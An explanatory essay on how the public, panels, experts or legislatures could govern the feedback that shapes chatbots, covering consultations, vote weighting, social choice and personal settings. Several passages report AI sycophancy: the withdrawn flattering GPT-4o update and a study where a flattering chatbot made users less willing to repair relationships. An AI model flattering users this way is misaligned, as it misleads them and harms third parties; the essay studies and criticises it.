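The best-known early experiment in AI is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly by having an AI judge compare answers against a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the country's population, proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to accept, reject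 or skip, and groups people who vote alike.

Anthropic's staff removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across opinion groups, and reworded them for training. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, including age and disability. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. This is unusually good evidence that public input can change a model, because the comparison isolates the effect of that input. But Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. It later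 added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of the disagreements, deciding for itself which changes to make.

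Editing the Model Spec doesn't automatically change the model. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the document, and when it published the earlier version, it acknowledged that they still had considerable room to improve. To measure the effect of the public's input, OpenAI would need a comparison like Anthropic's, between a model trained on the old wording and one trained on the new.

An *alignment assembly* is a public discussion, often held online, about what AI should do. In early 2024, Open Future, a European think tank, and Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, held one on AI and the commons. People from the open knowledge movement used Polis to vote on principles for regulating generative AI. Earlier discussions at a Creative Commons summit had helped shape those principles. The participants produced a set of shared priorities for policymakers.

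| Consultation | Who took part | What they decided | Was a provider bound by it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Which principles to recommend | No | A small research model became less biased, and Claude's constitution gained one principle |
| AI and the commons, 2024 | People from the open-knowledge movement | Priorities for regulating AI | No | No model |
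| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How they thought models should behave | No | Some wording in the Model Spec |

None of these exercises gave people power over the rules or concerned how much weight a provider should give to users' ratings. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism.

A different assembly in Taiwan had more effect because the legislature acted on its recommendations. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including fake advertisements made with AI. In July the legislature passed a law that required large platforms to check who was paying for their advertisements. The assembly's recommendations were not binding, and the law also had other supporters.

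Even when a consultation is easy to take part in, a few people choose most of what is discussed. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examined 118 Polis conversations with 113,257 participants in total, of whom only 15.8% wrote a statement. The others voted on statements written by someone else. Whoever writes the opening statements and decides which new ones to admit therefore has a good deal of influence.

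### Could millions of users take part?

People are more likely to take part when they have a lot at stake, when participating takes little time or effort, and when they can see that it makes a difference. Their decisions are guaranteed to have an effect only if someone is required to carry them out. Users of a popular chatbot differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions.

The stakes are low for someone who occasionally asks for a recipe and could switch to another chatbot. They are much higher for a blind person who relies on a model to describe letters and medicine packets, or for a pupil whose teacher uses one to mark essays. An average across all users would hide how much these groups have at stake.

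Making an informed decision takes much longer than clicking. If 500 million people each spent half an hour reading about a proposed change to a reward signal, they would spend 250 million hours in total. A panel of 500 people studying it full-time for a week would spend 20,000 hours. Providers could afford to pay the panel's members, which would make it easier for people on low incomes to take part.

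One person also has very little effect on a mass vote, because a single vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If a million others are equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an even split is about 1 in 1,250. If 51% of them lean one way, it is practically zero. In a body of 15 whose members are equally likely to vote either way, the chance that the other 14 split evenly is about 1 in 5, so each member has much more reason to study the question.

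Providers could show everybody else the effect of participation by answering each recommendation in public. For important recommendations, they could also train two otherwise identical models, one with the recommended change and one without, and publish how they differ. Most providers don't reply to people who leave comments, so this would be a considerable improvement.

The number of people who take part doesn't determine whether their decisions are binding. A few dozen members of a lagoon cooperative in Turkey could change their own fishing rules, while the votes of 668,872 Facebook users did not bind the company. A provider could commit to following participants' decisions in its company charter or in a contract with an outside body, or a law could require it to. The obligation could be narrow, covering, for example, only decisions on how much to reward user approval, with exceptions for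 those that would break the law or fail a safety test the provider had published in advance. If the test didn't have to be published in advance, the provider could describe any unwelcome decision as unsafe.

A few hundred users could make these decisions together if they were paid, well informed and given the authority, whereas millions of scattered users realistically could not.

### Small groups inside larger ones

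Ostrom's eighth principle describes how large systems divide up rule-making. For example, farmers on one branch of an irrigation canal set their own watering schedule, and a larger body with members from each branch decides how much water each branch gets. People deal mostly with matters they know, and the larger body doesn't have to settle every dispute within a branch.

For a chatbot, 15 bodies of 15 people might each cover one area, such as medical questions, schoolwork or conversations in Polish. The schoolwork body could include pupils and parents as well as teachers. Its members might read a sample of complaints, with the users' permission, and decide which ones are relevant to everyone who asks for help with an essay. Each body would send a delegate to a council, which would handle disputes and anything that affected the whole model. Waddington and colleagues found that programmes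 work better through local organisations than with unorganised citizens, which is a reason to involve unions, patients' groups and similar organisations from the start.

A shared model differs from a canal in that one group's decision is more likely to affect the others. If farmers on one branch of a canal change their rota, the other branches can usually carry on as before. But training a shared model to give shorter answers about homework may also shorten its answers about medicines. The provider could test for such side effects before release and send any serious ones to the council. If there were many, the council would make most of the decisions, and the small groups would have little independence left.

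In some cases the provider could avoid the problem by giving the model separate instructions for schoolwork instead of retraining it. The schoolwork body could then make a rule that applies only to schoolwork.

### Capture by organised minorities

Small governing bodies are easier to take over than large ones. In Botswana's Khama Rhino Sanctuary, a small minority controlled decisions and benefits although the land belonged to the whole community. At Ghana's Avu Lagoon, local elites used their positions to take back conservation land for their own crops. Imbo and colleagues found similar problems in many of the countries they reviewed.

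If 2% of a chatbot's users belonged to a campaign and half of them voted, while only 1% of everyone else did, the campaigners would cast about 51% of the votes. People voting more than once could make this worse. Polis recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so somebody who deletes it can return as a new participant. That is acceptable for finding out what people think, but a binding vote would need stronger identity checks.

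Choosing members by lottery greatly reduces the overrepresentation of campaigners but does not eliminate it, because people can decline. Suppose campaigners are 2% of those invited. If half of them accept and only 5% of other people do, campaigners make up about 17% of those willing to serve. They would rarely win a majority in a body of 15. The organisers could reduce their share further by paying members enough to persuade more of the others to accept.

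Nesting also lets a smaller group win. With 15 bodies of 15 members, a group that holds eight seats in each of eight bodies can choose eight of the council's 15 delegates. The group needs only 64 of the 225 members, or 28%, if they are spread across the right bodies. Such a distribution is unlikely under a lottery, but open elections give campaigners a reason to aim for it. If the council required a two-thirds majority, ten delegates would have to agree, and the group would need 80 members.

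Delegation can concentrate power too, and this can erode trust even when the people who hold that power use it well. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examined more than three years of activity in an online system that let members of Germany's Pirate Party vote on policy or pass their vote to someone they trusted. Some of the system's 13,836 users collected so many delegated votes that others questioned whether it was democratic, and many people stopped using it. The study found that these powerful users usually voted with the majority, so they changed fewer results than critics feared.

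The provider may be more likely than any campaign to capture the process, since it would have money, expertise and a permanent staff. If it chose the members, wrote the questions and supplied all the evidence, it could usually get the answer it wanted without breaking any rules. An independent secretariat and a budget fixed for several years would make this harder.

Some minorities, however, organise to protect themselves rather than to take over. Blind users may campaign hard because a bad update harms them far more than it harms anyone else, and a simple majority could easily overlook them. At Ghana's Wechiau Community Hippo Sanctuary, a management board that represented different ethnic groups and both sexes shared out the benefits fairly. Reserved seats could serve a similar purpose here, although somebody would have to decide which groups get them.

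Anthropic's experiment used another safeguard: it kept only the principles that had support across opinion groups. This stops one faction from imposing its views on the rest, but it also removes the questions people disagree on most. If the public's rules don't cover those questions, the company still decides them.

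## Which signals should count, and who should decide

Whoever makes the rules for feedback, whether a company or a panel of users, has to decide whose ratings count and by how much. Training on every rating equally is also a decision, and it favours some people over others.

### Counting votes or counting people

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot, and each rating counts as a vote for one of two ways of answering, A or B. Ten heavy users cast 50 votes each, and 90 light users cast 2 each. 80% of the heavy users support A, but only 30% of the light users do.

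A gets 400 votes from heavy users and 54 from light users, for a total of 454 out of 680 (67%). But only 8 heavy users and 27 light users prefer A, which is 35% of the people. The provider could also limit how many votes it counts from each person, and the winner would then depend on the limit.

| Rule | A's share of the count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote | 67% | A |
| Count at most 20 votes per person | 56% | A |
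| Count at most 10 votes per person | 48% | B |
| Count one vote per person | 35% | B |

Each rule can be defended. Heavy users know the product best and may depend on it for work, but most of the people it serves are light users. Choosing a rule means deciding whose wishes matter more, which is a political choice even when an engineer makes it by leaving a setting unchanged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this the "hidden ballot" in the formula that training minimises.

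In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an idealised model, training on pooled ratings affects people's welfare in the same way as answering each question by drawing a rater at random and following that person's choice. A rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the records, so in the example the draw would pick one of the ten heavy users 74% of the time.

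Harder training widens the difference. The Bradley–Terry formula scores A about 0.7 higher than B when A gets 67% of the votes, and about 0.6 lower when A gets 35%. If the model starts by using each style half the time and the training pressure β is 5, the same people with the same opinions produce a model that uses A in 97% of answers under the first rule and 4% under the last.

*InitGen* (2026), which describes an assistant that suggests questions to its users, reports a similar imbalance in practice. Very active users supplied more records and stronger click signals, so they disproportionately influenced training. A weight that adjusted for activity raised the click rate on suggestions by 5.7%, mostly among users who had previously responded less. Correcting for heavy use can therefore benefit a business, though clicks are a poor test of whether the correction was fair.

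Now add 100 people who never use the chatbot but are affected by it, such as pupils whose teacher uses it to comment on essays. If 20% of them prefer A, its support among all 200 people is 27.5%. If 70% do, its support is 52.5% and it wins. The provider can't find out which is true by reweighting its ratings, because these people left none. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims a model reflects human preferences should therefore specify whose.

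### Combining conflicting judgments

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers already make such decisions, often without examining the method. In the paper's example, 23 people rank three options: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

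| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places and count again | A, which beats B by 12 to 11 after C drops out |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options two at a time and, if the results form a circle, ignore the narrowest | B |

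Each option wins under one of the methods, even though nobody changed their mind or voted dishonestly. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's views of those two, unless one person dictates the result. The theory can't identify the correct method, but it can show which desirable properties each one lacks.

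Standard reward-model training behaves much like the Borda count, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot that millions of people share, but critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness.

The usual click to choose between two answers also doesn't record how much a person cares. An even split could mean that all the raters are indifferent or that they form two angry camps, and one comparison from each person can't show which. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also finds that when people differ, the standard method weights each person's preferences by roughly p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks a given answer. This weight is 0.24 for someone who picks it 60% of the time and about 0.05 for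 someone who picks it 95% of the time. Each unit of the second person's preference therefore counts about a fifth as much, which disadvantages a small group with a strong objection.

Asking better questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of preference in a population. Letting people mark several answers as acceptable may also show that they disagree less than it seemed. In the 321 judgments that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined, raters most often selected more than one answer. Keeping only the majority's choice discarded four out of five of the acceptances that one answer had received.

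The method of combining ratings also affects whether people can gain by lying. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person honestly rates an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so a provider that used the median would have less need to detect and punish this kind of exaggeration.

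### What people want from AI

Some disagreements would remain no matter how carefully a provider combined the ratings. For the PRISM dataset, researchers asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the replies by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

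Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". Chalkidis found that the developers of all six model families in his survey also named truthfulness as a goal, so developers and many of their users may be using the same word for conflicting goals.

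People disagreed openly on other questions. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many people also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two answers can't record.

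The participants were English-speaking online workers who wrote whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The coding was also partly subjective, and the two coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). The percentages are therefore rough, but the opposing requests are in the participants' own words.

People can also reward something other than what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. This is a reason to ask people what they want from a model as well as counting their clicks.

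### Weighting raters by a representative lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) try to correct for who happens to give feedback by borrowing the lotteries used to select citizens' assemblies. A program formed panels of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters, each roughly matching American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. It then set the odds of a lottery among these panels so that the rater least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

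Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the first, they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. In the second, they kept all 57,750 comparisons and gave each one the weight

π / N

where π is the rater's chance of selection and N is the number of comparisons that person left. Suppose two raters each have a 10% chance, and one left 50 comparisons while the other left 2. Each comparison then has a weight of 0.002 for the first rater and 0.05 for the second, so both people have the same total influence. If everyone in the 100-person example had the same chance of selection, this formula would reduce A's share from 67% to 35%.

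GPT‑5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the principles that Americans proposed in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the single panel beat the one trained on everybody's unweighted comparisons 61.8% of the time. The model that used weights beat it 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage. The order was the same for two smaller models.

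Part of the gain may come from changing how much influence each person had, rather than from representing the population. The ordinary model gave more influence to people who left more comparisons, while both lottery versions gave the same influence to each selected or equally weighted person. Sana and colleagues didn't test that change separately.

The single panel's large lead is also puzzling. They prove that training with the weights optimizes for the average of the goals that all possible panels would set, so representativeness alone doesn't explain why one panel did so much better. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of the study, and the others stood in for Americans with similar characteristics. A much better test would be to draw ten panels and compare the resulting models with one that gave every rater equal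 influence.

### Who could decide?

Someone still has to choose the population and the quotas for a lottery. The usual answer is the provider, which is responsible when its model causes harm and can act within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT‑4o update. But many of the provider's decisions have little to do with safety. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a model before and after its developer's alignment training. The original tended to put shareholders first, while the trained version favoured customers and employees. Neither order is neutral, and a business using the model wouldn't know which one it had adopted without testing.

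Even if a provider makes such choices well, people may still question why it should be the one to make them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites social media, where services improved while the public increasingly questioned why a handful of firms controlled online speech. Providers can reply that power should go with responsibility, since an injured user will sue the company and not a panel. This is a good argument for letting the provider stop a dangerous update, but a much weaker one for letting it decide how warm a chatbot should sound.

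Experts bound by published rules could judge things that users can't. For example, someone with severe anxiety may give a thumbs-up to reassurance that helps them go on avoiding what they fear. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) proposes a written constitution for AI in health care that would allow a range of therapeutic approaches. Developers would draw it up with the clinical professions after consulting people who have had treatment.

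Written rules, however, leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same lists of principles in two ways. A language model either read the whole list and chose between two answers, or each principle cast a vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a list includes both accuracy and brevity, for example, whoever applies it must decide which matters more. Rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%. Experts could reduce the ambiguity further by publishing their decisions on difficult examples, with reasons, as courts do.

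Contributors have a different claim, since they do the work. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) observes that users supply data but have little influence over how developers define a model's values. Contributors also know where the model fails them. The main objection is that they are a self-selected group, and a few of them may supply most of the ratings. Giving each person one vote would partly solve this, and paying a randomly chosen panel of contributors would bring in people who seldom rate anything. But the pupils in the earlier example would still have no say.

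A panel drawn from the affected public, or a legislature, could include them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes law as society's best attempt to turn disagreement into concrete rules, and contrasts law's openness with the secrecy of AI training. But it is hard to decide which public should be represented. Sana and colleagues made their raters resemble Americans, but people in Kenya and Brazil use the same models. A legislature might also order a provider to suppress the legislature's critics. On a panel of 145, a group that makes up 2% of the population would get about three seats. Separate national panels could handle questions whose answers can vary by country. Minorities and critics would also need protections that no ordinary majority could remove.

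### Where personal settings remove the conflict

Letting each user decide would avoid many of these disputes. In the 100-person example, 35 people could have A and 65 could have B. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and go to different ones. Settings work well for choices that mostly affect the user, such as the length of an answer or whether the chatbot sounds human. In PRISM, 12% of participants asked for some kind of customisation and only about 1% rejected it.

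Settings can't resolve a conflict when someone other than the user bears the harm. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering version felt more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher than the other group did. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

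The experiment measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. Still, a user who chooses a "supportive" setting may harm a partner who has no access to the settings. The same applies to a landlord who wants help misleading tenants.

Someone also has to choose the default, which matters because many people never change it. A setting works only if the model can still produce the selected behaviour. If training has almost eliminated a way of speaking, selecting it may produce a poor imitation. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

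The usual proposal is to let people adjust a model within limits that protect others. That seems right, but people still have to decide collectively what the limits are. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this problem of balancing majority rule against the values of individuals or small groups as increasingly important.

### Flattery and a minority's dialect

Two cases show where each possible decision-maker is likely to fail: when most users reward flattery, and when the majority's ratings push a minority's dialect or customs out of the model.

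| Who decides | Users reward flattery | The majority's ratings erase a dialect or custom |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Can correct it, but may lose users by doing so | May not notice unless it tests each group |
| Each user | Those who like flattery keep it, and other people bear some of the harm | Speakers can ask for their dialect, but can't control how others' chatbots treat them |
| Contributors | May well vote for it | The minority loses an ordinary vote |
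| Panel or legislature | Can hear from people whom flattery harms | The minority has a voice but few votes |
| Experts with published rules | Most likely to reject it | Depends on whether the experts know the community |

The best people to make decisions about flattery are those who can examine its consequences. A panel could read Cheng and colleagues' findings and hear from users' families before voting, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to an answer they just enjoyed. Experts might do even better, but they could also treat ordinary kindness as a fault.

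The dialect case is hypothetical, but preference tuning could produce it. Suppose 30% of raters prefer answers in a regional dialect, and the model initially uses it in 30% of its answers. With a training pressure of 5, that share falls to about 0.6%. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's answers *preference collapse*. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which training further amplified majority views.

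Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting each person with a welfare floor. Training gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the idea on choices by 2,387 people in the Community Alignment data. The standard method left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The floor limited this harm, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences substantially lowered the welfare of others.

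Letting each person choose a setting can do more good than a floor that limits how much anyone loses. Suppose 95 people each gain 1 unit and five dialect speakers each lose 10 if a model always answers in the standard language, instead of picking between it and the dialect with equal probability. The net gain is 45 units. If nobody may lose more than 2 units, the model can use the standard language in only 60% of answers, and the net gain falls to 9. If the model answers each person in the language they prefer, everyone gains and the total is 145.

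Settings protect dialect speakers only in their own conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) that found that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A job applicant can't change the settings of an employer's chatbot, and a religious minority can't control how a chatbot explains its wedding customs to everybody else. These cases need a rule that applies to all users.

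### Dividing the decisions

Since each answer fails in some cases, it makes more sense to divide the decisions than to give them all to one body. The following division would give each decision to people with the knowledge or standing to make it.

| Decision | Who should have the final say | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider may collect | Legislature for the minimum protections, then each person for their own conversations | Nobody can consent on behalf of the other people in a conversation |
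| Which signals it discards | Provider for spam and fraud, a panel advised by experts for everything else | An auditor checks samples of discarded feedback |
| How it weights the rest | Panel drawn by lottery from users and affected non-users | The panel chooses among versions that have passed safety tests |
| What no vote may override | Legislature, and a charter published in advance | Changes need a large majority and a waiting period |
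| Who can halt an update | Provider, regulator or panel | A panel's halt expires after 30 days unless the regulator extends it |

The second and third decisions are linked because discarding a signal gives it a weight of zero. Even if a panel gave a minority's complaints the same weight as everyone else's, a filter could still remove most of them as personal taste. If the filter kept 50% of the majority's complaints and 10% of the minority's, it would cut the minority's relative influence to a fifth. So the panel should approve the filter's general rules, including the test for whether a complaint is relevant to other users. But the provider needs to act alone against fraud because it may have only hours to respond.

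The auditor should report results separately for different groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall average of 50%. Very small groups are harder to check because the data may include too few of their members.

The provider could show panel members finished versions of the model and explain the differences, so they wouldn't need to understand every number in the training program. Han and colleagues' three training runs at Meta would have suited this well, since the panel could have compared the extra hearts with the loss of helpfulness. The provider would still choose which versions to show, so the panel should be able to ask for another one.

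The charter would contain the few rules that neither ratings nor a panel could change. One might forbid the provider from rewarding agreement with a claim it knows to be false. Another might forbid an update that makes the model much worse for speakers of a dialect, even if the average user prefers the update. The list should be short, because each rule takes a decision away from the panel.

Stopping an update is usually less risky than releasing one because the old version still works, so several bodies can safely have the power to stop an update. An exception is a security fix, which the provider should be able to release at once and explain afterwards. The 30-day limit would keep a panel from making a temporary halt permanent.

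### What a commons would add

Consumer choice already works for some of these problems. If a chatbot is slow or irritating, people can switch, so the provider has a strong reason to improve it. But people affected by someone else's use of the model can't switch, and competition may encourage flattery if customers enjoy it.

Ordinary regulation can protect people who aren't customers, but it is better at setting limits than at choosing among the many lawful ways to train a model. For example, a legislature can ban discrimination against dialect speakers, but it can't sensibly vote every few weeks on how much a thumbs-up should count. A regulator that adjusted that weight every few weeks would be managing the product itself.

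A commons approach would give people a continuing say over those lawful choices. They could change a weight that wasn't working, appoint someone to check that the provider had followed their decision, and settle a complaint about a filter without going to court. They would still need the law or a contract to make their decisions binding, and competition to keep the product good.

A panel would be worth the expense only for some models. It would add little for a coding assistant, because programmers who dislike the assistant can change its settings or buy another one, and their ratings seldom affect anyone else's language or family life. It would add much more for a general chatbot that schools and employers use on people who never chose it.
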